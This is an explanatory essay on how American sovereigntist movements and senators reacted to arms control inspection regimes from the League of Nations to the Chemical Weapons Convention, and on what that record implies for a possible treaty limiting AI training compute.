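# How sovereignty-minded political movements have engaged with international arms control, and what their record implies for an AI treaty

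## Who are the sovereignty-minded movements, and what does arms control ask of them?

Sovereignty-minded movements treat national, constitutional or local self-government as a reason in itself to refuse or limit international obligations. Writers on American foreign policy call their members sovereigntists. These movements matter to arms control because a treaty that limits weapons often lets outsiders check that each country is complying. This checking, called verification, can extend into military bases, private factories and the towns around them.

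Some researchers and campaigners now want governments to agree to pause training of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, or to cap the chips and processing power ("compute") that go into them. Governments could not verify that other countries were complying without learning something about what happens in their data centres. No compute treaty has yet taken effect, so the best evidence of how sovereigntists would respond to one is how they responded to inspectors looking for nuclear and chemical weapons. Most of that evidence is American, because US treaties need the Senate's approval and the debates left a long public record.

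### What people defend when they defend sovereignty

People use "sovereignty" to mean at least three things. One is national independence, the country's freedom to act without anyone's permission. Another is the principle that only institutions set up by the constitution may make law for citizens. A third is state or local control, which its defenders guard against Washington as much as against foreigners. Patrick's *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017), a book on these American debates, instead divides sovereignty into authority (the right to make the rules), autonomy (freedom of action) and influence (the power to get results). In this scheme, a country can trade one part for another. By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical arms, the United States gave up some autonomy and gained influence over whether others could have such weapons. Patrick calls this a sovereignty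 bargain, and thinks Americans usually overstate how much they lose by it.

The classic argument for national independence came in the fight over the League of Nations, the peace organisation that President Woodrow Wilson helped design in Paris. In March 1919 Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader of the Senate, debated the League with A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, before some 3,000 people in Boston. Lodge mainly attacked a clause pledging members to defend one another's territory, which he said could send Americans to die in distant conflicts. He also warned that foreigners would gain a say in immigration and tariffs, and that the text gave members no way to withdraw. Lowell replied that the League's Council could not order anything, and that even its advice would bind members only if all of them, including the United States, agreed. Critics also charged that the League's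 disarmament provisions intruded on Congress's power to raise armies. Lowell answered that practically every treaty limits some power Congress could otherwise use, which is why the Senate has to consent first. Lodge did not oppose every league. *The Sovereignty Wars* recounts that he wanted this one amended and complained that Wilson had never shown senators a draft. The Senate rejected the treaty for the last time in March 1920.

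A generation later, the dispute was about the Constitution and the powers of the states. In 1920 the Supreme Court had held, in *Missouri v. Holland*, that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers not given to the federal government to the states, does not limit the power to make treaties. Some Americans concluded that a president and Senate could do by treaty what Congress could not do by statute. John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a constitutional amendment to prevent this. Brownell (1953), testifying against the plan as Eisenhower's attorney general, divided its supporters into two camps. One wanted to confine treaties to matters that were not "domestic" and to undo *Missouri v. Holland*, which Brownell rejected outright. Bricker's own camp worried that a treaty might override constitutional rights. Brownell took this more seriously, but argued that the courts had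 always placed the Constitution above treaties.

Ruggie (2003), in *American Exceptionalism, Exemptionalism and Global Governance*, traces the states'-rights camp's fear of international interference to Jim Crow, the South's racial segregation laws. The Senate could not approve the United Nations Charter in 1945 without Southern Democrats' votes, so American negotiators added a clause barring the UN from matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The Bricker campaign was in part a reaction to the UN human rights treaties that followed. In a State Department paper, *Views of U.S. Departments and Agencies*, the Atomic Energy Commission warned that Bricker's resolution and a companion measure could cast doubt on existing atomic agreements, and it worried about long-term uranium purchases from other governments. The most disputed wording, the "which" clause, would have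 let a treaty take effect inside the country only through legislation that would have been valid without the treaty. Time's *The Bricker Amendment* described this as a return to the spirit of the Articles of Confederation, the weak charter that preceded the Constitution. In 1954 one version of the amendment fell one vote short in the Senate.

### Why 34 senators can stop a treaty

Brownell's main reassurance was that a bad treaty would never get through. Article II of the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. When all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67, so 34 can block it. The League treaty failed on its final vote in 1920 despite a majority of 49 to 35. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president always needs votes from the other party. Sovereigntists can therefore defeat a treaty without persuading the country or even most of the Senate,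 and they can reach 34 votes with the help of senators who oppose it for entirely different reasons.

By simple majority, the Senate can attach conditions to its consent. These conditions bind the president in how the United States carries out the treaty, and opponents often use them to get what they want without defeating it. After the Senate consents, the president decides whether to ratify the treaty.

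In *U.S. Sovereignty at Bay?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a critic of the modern sovereigntists makes much the same point as Brownell. The critic argues that talk of an existential threat to democracy is hard to take seriously because the Senate already turns treaties down or adds reservations that keep the Constitution supreme. But sovereigntists who trust the Senate's two-thirds rule can still worry about executive agreements, which presidents make without that vote. Time reported in the 1950s that the executive branch was making about 100 of these a day under NATO alone, and part of Bricker's amendment was aimed at them.

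### The modern case

The position revived in the 1990s, after the Cold War, when governments negotiated new treaties on war crimes, land mines and climate amid talk of "global governance". The term means that governments, international bodies and private groups manage world problems together without a world state. The sovereigntists' objections concern consent, accountability and enforcement.

Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist then at Cornell, gave the fullest account of consent in *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (2005). He accepts that states can bind themselves even on matters of war, as they have done for centuries in treaties of alliance, but denies that they can give an outside body the exclusive and final say on when a promise applies and when changed circumstances have ended it. In his view, a government must be able to repudiate the treaties it makes, as Congress can repeal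 its own statutes. Otherwise it could use its constitutional powers to escape the constitution, which he thinks happened in the European Union. This test seems to leave room for an inspector who reports his findings, provided each government decides for itself how to respond.

Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, two law professors, made a narrower claim about consent. In a 1997 article, they argued that federal courts should not apply customary international law, the rules that arise from states' settled practice rather than signed texts, unless Congress authorised them to. According to *Customary International Law and the Question of Legitimacy*, a reply in the *Harvard Law Review*'s online forum, the Supreme Court seemed to reject that argument in 2004. The dispute was mainly about judges' powers and did not cast doubt on treaties approved by two thirds of the Senate.

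The most combative voice on accountability was John Bolton, a lawyer at the American Enterprise Institute who later became ambassador to the UN. Bolton (2000), in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, describes a small, tireless party of "Globalists" opposed by a vast, inattentive party of "Americanists". His best argument is that an advocacy group that loses at home can argue its case again at an international conference, where no voter can remove it, and then press the result on the government that turned it down. David Rivkin and Lee Casey agree that self-government is at stake. But in *The Rocky Shoals of International Law*, they also hold that the United States is bound by the older law of nations, the rules that govern dealings between states, and they urge presidents to shape those rules instead of walking away.

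The oldest complaint against arms treaties in particular is about enforcement. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* points to the naval limits of the 1920s and to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, by which 63 nations renounced war, and argues that such schemes depend on somebody being willing to punish violators. Rabkin adds that appeals against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop India or Pakistan. He half acknowledges that any body strong enough to enforce a ban would be the unaccountable power that sovereigntists fear. His solution is to leave force with national governments.

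### Spiro's attack and the reply

Peter Spiro, then a law professor at Hofstra University, gave this school its name. Spiro (2000), in *The New Sovereigntists*, called its doctrine "international law a la carte" and rebutted its arguments. He wrote that vague treaty language is no bar to joining, since the Constitution's guarantee of due process was vague until courts refined it. He also argued that international organisations answer to their member states, and that countries breaking their word is no more reason to reject treaties than murder is to repeal homicide laws. His larger complaint was that sovereigntism supplies a respectable, all-purpose excuse for staying out and so avoids any argument over whether a given treaty is good policy. He said it "drove" the Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear test explosions.

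That last claim is weaker than it looks. Spiro's article quotes law professors and think-tank writers but no senators. Bolton listed the same vote among the signs that the Americanists were waking up. Spiro, as a critic of the idea, and Bolton, as a champion of it, both had reason to credit it with the result, but neither showed that it had changed any votes.

Bradley and Goldsmith replied in a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, which had published Spiro's article. They wrote that the label was his, not theirs, and that the idea that a nation can choose which international laws to accept was not new. They argued that international law gets its legitimacy from national consent, that the power to consent includes the power to refuse, and that asking whether a treaty fits American interests and constitutional standards does not mean rejecting international law. They also thought that advocates who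 treat more international law as good in itself provoke the hostility they complain about. Bradley and Goldsmith have the stronger argument on consent, since the Constitution gives the Senate a vote on treaties so that it can sometimes refuse. Their letter does not really address Spiro's charge that constitutional language can stand in for an argument about policy.

Spiro also predicted that economic pressure would bring the United States into line. He cited the boycott of French wine that helped push President Chirac to back down from further nuclear tests in the 1990s. By *Sovereigntism's Twilight* (2013), he granted that the movement was doing well in universities and the Supreme Court but still insisted it was bound to fail.

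### What verification asks a country to permit

Any arms treaty limits a state's freedom of action. Zanders, in a study of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a security regime, describes an exchange in which states accept limits on absolute sovereignty because they expect mutual restraint to make them safer than arming alone would. How much they give up depends heavily on how compliance is verified, and some treaties have had almost no verification. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains no verification provisions, and that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty left verification to separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

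When a treaty does provide for checking, the methods can be roughly ordered from least to most intrusive. The least intrusive are national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which watch from outside the other side's territory. They can count missile silos but cannot see inside a factory. Next are data declarations, in which each party lists what it has. The *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* requires a state to declare its chemical weapons, any it abandoned on another party's territory, and any plant that has made more than a tonne of them a year since 1946. Routine on-site inspections check those lists at declared sites. Permanent monitoring posts a foreign team at a factory gate to check what comes out. The most intrusive method is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, declared or not, at another party's request, and it is the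 only one designed to catch what a government left off its list.

| Method | What the government must permit | What a firm must permit | What a town must permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Foreign satellites overhead, without jamming or deliberate concealment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data declarations | The release of facts about its own forces and industry | Official collection of reports, some on commercially sensitive work | Very little, unless the list of local plants becomes public |
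| Routine inspection | Entry and legal protection for foreign inspectors | Access to declared buildings and records | Occasional foreign visitors at a known plant |
| Permanent monitoring | A resident foreign team, for years | Checks on goods leaving the gate | Foreign neighbours who need housing and services |
| Challenge inspection | Entry at short notice to a place it never listed | Access even if it has never made the banned item | A visit with little or no warning |

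Managed access makes the more intrusive inspections less intrusive. It lets the inspected side shroud equipment or limit entry, as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. Sovereigntists also care about how the treaty is carried out domestically. *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* covers the national authority and penal legislation that the treaty requires of each party. With these in place, a company's first contact with the treaty is likely to be with its own government. Whether the Constitution allows foreign inspectors onto private property at all is a separate legal question.

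It also matters who does the checking. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, observes that under two-party treaties each side verified for itself, whereas treaties with many members usually give the task to an international organisation, and that this has itself become a source of distrust. The distrust dates back at least to 1955, when a speech in the Congressional Record mocked a proposed disarmament "Authority" with power to verify all armed forces, police included, as "a little tin god". An international inspectorate is less hostile than an inspector from a rival state, but from Rabkin's point of view it is potentially more dangerous, because it may claim to decide who has broken the rules, while the rival's government has no authority over the country being inspected.

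### Sovereigntists, hawks and partisans

Opponents of a treaty can vote against it for very different reasons. Sovereigntists object to the source of the obligation, or to foreigners having authority on home soil. Hawks favour military strength and confrontation with rivals, and ask whether the treaty leaves the country weaker. Partisans do not want a president of the other party to have a success. Inspections divide sovereigntists and hawks. Hawks who expect the rival to cheat will demand more intrusive inspections of its territory, and since treaty rights are usually reciprocal, this means more intrusive inspections at home, which sovereigntists want least.

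Bolton belongs in both camps, but one of his objections is an unusually clear example of the sovereigntist argument on its own. After the 1999 vote, the Clinton administration said it would continue to refrain from nuclear tests. Bolton did not dispute the president's constitutional power to do that, but he was angry that the administration based the duty to refrain on a convention on treaty law that the Senate had never approved.

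Party affiliation is a poor guide to who belongs to these movements. Eisenhower, a Republican, fought the Bricker Amendment, which a senator from his own party had written, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Bricker Amendment*, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader, saved him. Johnson had already told Secretary of State Dulles in June 1953 that he expected Eisenhower to stand firm, as Dulles reported to the president in *Bricker Amendment* (1953). A senator's appeal to sovereignty is also weak evidence of a sovereigntist motive. *The Sovereignty Wars* warns that opportunists use the word because it shuts down argument. Better evidence comes from what a senator does when sovereignty and other motives would lead to different choices, such as when the treaty comes from a president of the same party, when negotiators add a right to shroud equipment, or when the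 administration offers more money for weapons.

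## Who accepted and who refused inspectors during the Cold War?

For most of the Cold War the United States asked for inspectors and the Soviet Union refused them. Americans demanded access to Soviet territory for some forty years without having to work out in detail what they would allow in return. When the Soviet Union accepted inspectors in 1987, the Reagan administration began cutting back its own proposal within months.

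### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman at the United Nations, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and its inspectors would search for secret work. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Baruch also insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to shield a violator from punishment.

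The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before settling the controls. Moscow would not give up its veto, and it treated foreign control of its industry as interference in its internal affairs. It also had a secret bomb project that inspectors might have found. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further. A witness in the 1963 U.S. Senate hearing *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* said only that the proposals "did not succeed".

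The international authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have run nuclear plants inside the United States and had the final say on violations. Rabkin later argued that no state may hand over that power. The Senate never had to vote on the plan because Moscow refused it.

### Why a test ban seemed to need inspectors

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and pressure grew for a ban on testing. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996), a technical history of the early negotiations, describes two sides that disagreed much as they had in 1946. The Soviets wanted to stop testing first and set up controls afterwards, because they thought inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The Americans wanted controls first, because they feared a closed society could test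 in secret and pull ahead.

In July 1958 Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to establish what instruments could detect. Tests in the atmosphere gave off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and tests at sea sent sound through the water. A deep underground test gave off only seismic waves, which earthquakes produce as well. The experts had data from a single underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada the year before. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

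The direction in which the ground first moves can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave lifts the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first drops. The method fails when background vibration hides a weak first movement. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which he believed would identify 90 percent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which came to 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Western delegates wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

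The gap then seemed to widen. After more Nevada tests in October 1958, American seismologists concluded that far more earthquakes than they had thought would look like a five-kiloton bomb. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect 100 to 500 such earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a state could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity, perhaps weakening the signal by a factor of 300. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva, Bethe thought the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned" at how much cheating the Americans believed them capable of.

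Romney's estimate was far too high. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. Nobody had the data to show that in 1959, so the estimate made a treaty without inspectors look reckless.

### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events, which it estimated would mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow offered three that August, according to a chronology in Time, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By then it had also broken a three-year pause in testing with a series it had obviously been preparing for some time. The Kennedy administration was also ready to accept 20 inspections a year in the United States, so an American president had formally offered to admit foreign inspectors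 a quarter of a century before any came.

The United States asked for fewer inspections as seismology improved. From 1959 the government funded Project VELA, a large research programme in the field. By 1962 better records had lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Washington reduced its request to between 12 and 20 inspections, and then to between eight and ten.

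Khrushchev reopened the subject after the Cuban missile crisis. In a letter of 19 December 1962 he gave up what the Arms Control Association calls Moscow's "absolute opposition" to inspections and offered two or three a year. He seems to have thought he was accepting an American offer, because he believed Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy minister that Washington might settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The misunderstanding lasted for months, and in April 1963 the State Department was still preparing its ambassador in Moscow to deny, if asked, that the United States had meant to give that impression (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

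Kennedy's letter also addressed the Soviet worry about spies. He would accept any reasonable precautions on the journey, provided the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and move freely within a limited area around it. This proposal was an early version of managed access. Khrushchev replied that inspection was in general unnecessary, and that he was offering two or three visits only to reach an agreement.

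In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying limits on AI, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. This is mostly right. The American figure did fall as estimates of Soviet earthquakes fell, but no calculation showed that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. That spring the Harvard Crimson pointed out that advances in seismology made the American insistence look unwarranted. Richards and Zavales's history broadly supports this, since by the late 1960s monitoring met the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the worldwide network.

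A compromise of five inspections might not have secured a comprehensive ban, because Kennedy also needed the Senate's approval. On 31 January 1963 Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, told a group of influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive ban probably lacked the votes even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

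The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet delegates agreed in Moscow to ban explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each government could detect them with its own instruments. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. The treaty had five short articles and did not mention verification. Testing moved underground, where six countries carried out more than 1,500 explosions over the next three decades.

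### The Senate fight of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty had no inspectors or international authority, so it gave sovereigntists little to object to. Its leading opponents argued that it would weaken the United States or that the Soviets would break it. Teller testified that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of its weapons, and told senators that if they consented to the treaty, they would have "given away the future safety of this country". Strom Thurmond, then a South Carolina Democrat, entered an article about a "Destruction Gap" by Chester Ward, a retired admiral, into the Congressional Record (1963).

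Frank Lausche, an Ohio Democrat, listed nearly twenty broken Soviet promises for Secretary of State Dean Rusk. The last was a promise to let neutral inspectors confirm that the missiles had left Cuba, but Fidel Castro would not admit them. Rusk did not dispute the list. He replied that the Soviets would find it hard to hide a violation of this treaty, and that the Senate should ask whether American interests would be safe if one happened. He thought they would be. Lausche said he would vote no.

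The most damaging criticism came from a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, where six of the seven members supported a report that warned of "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages". Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican leading the race for his party's presidential nomination, wanted to make the treaty conditional on the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Cuba. He had said this would make the treaty acceptable even to its harshest critics, but Time's *The Congress* reported that he admitted on the floor that he would vote against the treaty even if the troops left. The Senate rejected his reservation 75 to 17, according to that day's wire story in the University Daily Kansan, *Goldwater Ties A-Treaty to Cuba Policy* (1963).

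On the same day, John Tower, a Texas Republican, offered a reservation to delay the treaty until its parties had added adequate on-site inspections. It lost 76 to 16 (Voteview, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*, 1963). The senators who voted for it were asking for more foreign inspection. Under the equal quotas in the American proposals, this would have meant allowing Soviet inspectors into the United States too. The reservation would also have reopened the dispute that had blocked an agreement for five years.

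Kennedy got his two thirds largely by satisfying the military. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the Chiefs could recommend the treaty only with four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests, to keep improving the arsenal
- modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviets broke the treaty
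- better American means of monitoring the treaty and detecting violations

Kennedy supported all four safeguards in private talks with the Chiefs. In exchange for their testimony supporting the treaty, the Chiefs got more underground testing, but their support was still grudging. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, said he would probably have advised against the treaty had it still been a proposal, according to Papers Past's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought Kennedy had paid "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

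Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, also had "grave doubts" at first. He came to support the treaty, and he and the Democratic leader asked Kennedy for a letter that Dirksen could read aloud. In it Kennedy gave assurances that the country would stay ready to resume testing, would act if the Soviets used Cuba to evade the ban, and could still use nuclear weapons in its defence. Towards the end of the debate, many critics wrote to their senators, but most senators and staff believed that somebody had organised the letters and paid them little attention. On 24 September 1963 the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, 14 more votes than the treaty needed.

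### "Anytime, anywhere"

Over the next two decades the United States signed several more arms agreements without intrusive inspections. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped long-range missiles, depended on satellites because Moscow still refused inspectors. American hawks came to see the lack of inspectors as an invitation to cheat. The Reagan administration replaced the old standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, by which it meant inspectors on the ground. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) cited past Soviet violations and called verification perhaps the most critical part of any new treaty.

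The first real Soviet concession came in the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement among 35 states on large military exercises. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the American inspection agency, any signatory could send a four-person team to observe an exercise of more than 17,000 troops, and the host had no right to refuse. Countries carried out only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American.

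By then Reagan and Gorbachev were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, which could strike Soviet or Western European cities within minutes. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place", a demand that became known as "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets surprised them by agreeing, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised the subject in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered more extensive verification than the Americans were prepared to accept.

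In August Reagan approved a much narrower proposal that dropped the demand for continuous inspection at Soviet missile plants and sharply limited short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspect sites. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*) that the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to prohibit challenge inspections wherever Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to them near their own sensitive bases. Officials also pointed out that Gorbachev had agreed in July to give up the missiles worldwide, which would make a hidden force harder to maintain.

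Inspecting private industry was also a problem, mainly because of what the Soviets might learn there. American planners had been considering two-hour-notice inspections and six resident teams of 100 people on each side. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported that Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said the intelligence community was divided over allowing Soviet inspectors into American production plants. Officials were weighing what American inspectors would learn about Soviet cheating against what Soviet inspectors would learn about American secrets, a trade-off that any AI treaty would also face. None of the objections they described concerned the Constitution or foreigners' authority over Americans.

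Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, was open about the retreat in a speech a week after the signing, filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections anytime and anywhere, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was not in American interests. He thought a lesser system would do because, although the Soviets might hide some missiles, they could not test them, train crews or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, so the missiles would have little military value.

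### How the INF inspections worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total. Reagan created the On-Site Inspection Agency within the Defense Department to send out American inspectors and escort Soviet ones. Early estimates put its size at up to 400 staff and its budget at more than $120 million a year. The treaty took effect in June 1988 and inspections began on 1 July.

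1. Each side first checked the other's declarations. Within 60 days the Americans could send ten-person teams to 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The Soviets could visit 31 American sites in the United States and five Western European countries. Inspectors entered through named airports, and escorts met them there and stayed with them throughout.
2. As each country destroyed its missiles, the other's inspectors watched and signed a report.
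3. When a base or factory had given up its missiles, inspectors returned to confirm that none were left.
4. After that, each side could visit former missile sites on short notice to make sure that the missiles had not come back. The treaty allowed 20 such visits a year at first, and fewer later.
5. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors living next to one of the other's factories for at least three years and at most thirteen.

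Resident inspection survived more nearly intact than any other part of "anytime, anywhere," despite the August proposal to give up plant monitoring. Americans went to the Soviet town of Votkinsk, where a plant had assembled the SS-20, the main missile the treaty banned, and also made the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times (2012) explains that the Americans had to be sure nobody was smuggling out an SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25. They watched the gate around the clock and patrolled the perimeter. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They lived among local residents, who got used to them.

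The inspections were far more intrusive than anything the superpowers had accepted before, though less intrusive than hawks had once demanded, because neither side could search a place that the other had not listed as a missile site. In the first full year, the two countries together had the right to more than 340 inspections. The United States needed the consent of the five allies that housed its missiles, and made a separate agreement with them to admit Soviet teams. By the end, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

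### The campaign against Reagan's treaty

Some of Reagan's oldest supporters turned against him. The Conservative Caucus, a pressure group led by Howard Phillips, ran newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who made concessions to Hitler at Munich. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, led the opposition in the Senate.

The opponents' most serious argument was that the treaty would let the Soviets keep a large secret force of missiles. A newspaper cutting in the same CIA file describes a Pentagon split in early 1988 over how many SS-20s the Soviets had. Moscow declared 650, and Shultz accepted the figure. According to the newspaper's sources, Carlucci, by then defence secretary, asked the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower a higher estimate. Other senators wanted to postpone destroying the missiles until NATO and the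 Warsaw Pact had dealt with the Soviet advantage in conventional forces in Europe. Nitze called this most unwise, since NATO had faced the same imbalance before the SS-20s arrived.

Hawks usually complained that the treaty gave the Americans too little access to Soviet territory, but not every sceptic wanted more inspection. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, called on-site inspection "overrated and potentially mischievous" and argued for relying on technical intelligence and common sense.

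The Senate consented to the treaty on 27 May 1988, two days before the Moscow summit, by 93 votes to 5. Four of the five were conservative Republicans, including Helms, and the fifth was Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina. The large majority is weak evidence that senators had accepted foreign inspectors in principle, because the treaty removed more than twice as many Soviet missiles as American ones, most Democrats favoured arms control, and Reagan had the credibility at home that *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien) attributes to hawks who make peace. The vote does show that a treaty could place resident Soviet inspectors at an American plant without losing many votes when its other terms were good.

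### Was the demand for inspectors sincere?

Many Soviet officials, and some Americans, suspected that demands for inspection were a way to avoid an agreement, and there is some evidence for this. Goldwater asked for a concession on Cuba that he admitted would not change his vote. Senator Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat who wanted a test ban, told The Harvard Crimson during the deadlock that Senate opposition had little to do with the number of inspection stations. Many of his colleagues thought that more testing, which might produce a decisive breakthrough, would serve the country better than a ban. In 1960 the Pentagon sponsored a study that put the cost of installing 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union at $1 billion to $5 billion. It assumed that the United States would build large airfields there and hire icebreakers to bring in supplies. Within weeks officials found the estimate inflated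 and declared the study invalid.

The negotiators' record, however, suggests that the United States was not using inspections as an excuse to avoid a treaty. It paid for research that reduced the number of inspections it needed. Federal support for seismology was about $0.7 million a year before 1960, and a White House panel recommended about $18 million, which Congress provided. The research also helped the United States watch foreign tests, so its motive was mixed, but it cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven as the results came in. It had offered to accept inspections at home. In 1987, the Reagan administration likewise kept a large part of what it had asked for, and by that December the Soviets had agreed in principle to inspections of suspect sites in the next treaty, on long-range weapons.

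The "anytime, anywhere" proposal fits neither account very well. Harahan notes that the United States had proposed on-site inspections to the Soviets for more than 30 years. Moscow always refused, so the U.S. agencies with the most to hide had little reason to fight the idea. They fought it in 1987, once Soviet inspectors were a real prospect. Most likely, the officials who proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections meant it but had not agreed with the intelligence agencies on how much inspection the United States itself could accept.

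The Soviet reversal was larger. In January 1963 Khrushchev would allow three inspections a year and considered even those unnecessary. Twenty-five years later, thirty American inspectors were living outside a Soviet missile factory. Soviet officials had objected for decades that inspectors would be spies. That risk remained, but Gorbachev wanted agreements badly enough to accept it.

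## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention win Senate approval in 1997?

The INF inspectors could visit only the missile bases and factories that the two governments had listed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in January 1993, international inspectors would visit private chemical plants that had never made a weapon, and any member could ask them to inspect any site on another member's territory. The Republican-controlled Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Sovereigntists lost the vote, but they had written much of the resolution that the Senate approved.

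### What the Convention bans and how inspectors check

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in wars between states, but countries could still make and store it. In the Senate debate of 23 April, Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, explained that Saddam Hussein had not broken the Protocol when he gassed Kurdish villagers in 1988, because he was attacking people inside Iraq (Congressional Record, 1997). The Convention closed these gaps by banning the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and it gave members until April 2007 to destroy the ones they had. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because Congress had decided in 1985 to destroy the American stockpile whatever other countries did.

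Checking compliance is difficult because many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is a raw material for plastics. Ink makers use thiodiglycol, which can also be turned into mustard gas. Inspectors who looked only at weapons factories would miss a company that secretly made such chemicals for a government, so the Convention covers civilian industry as well.

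It sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest ingredients, which have almost no civilian use. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry uses in larger quantities. Companies report what they make to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a new body in The Hague. Its staff check these reports in routine inspections. A challenge inspection has its own procedure:

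1. A member that suspects another of cheating sends the OPCW a request naming the site.
2. The OPCW's executive council, on which member governments sit, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and it needs a three-quarters majority to do so.
3. The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice that a team is coming. It cannot refuse, but it can bargain over the boundary of the area and keep the team outside for up to 108 hours after it lands.
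4. Inside the site, the rules of managed access apply.

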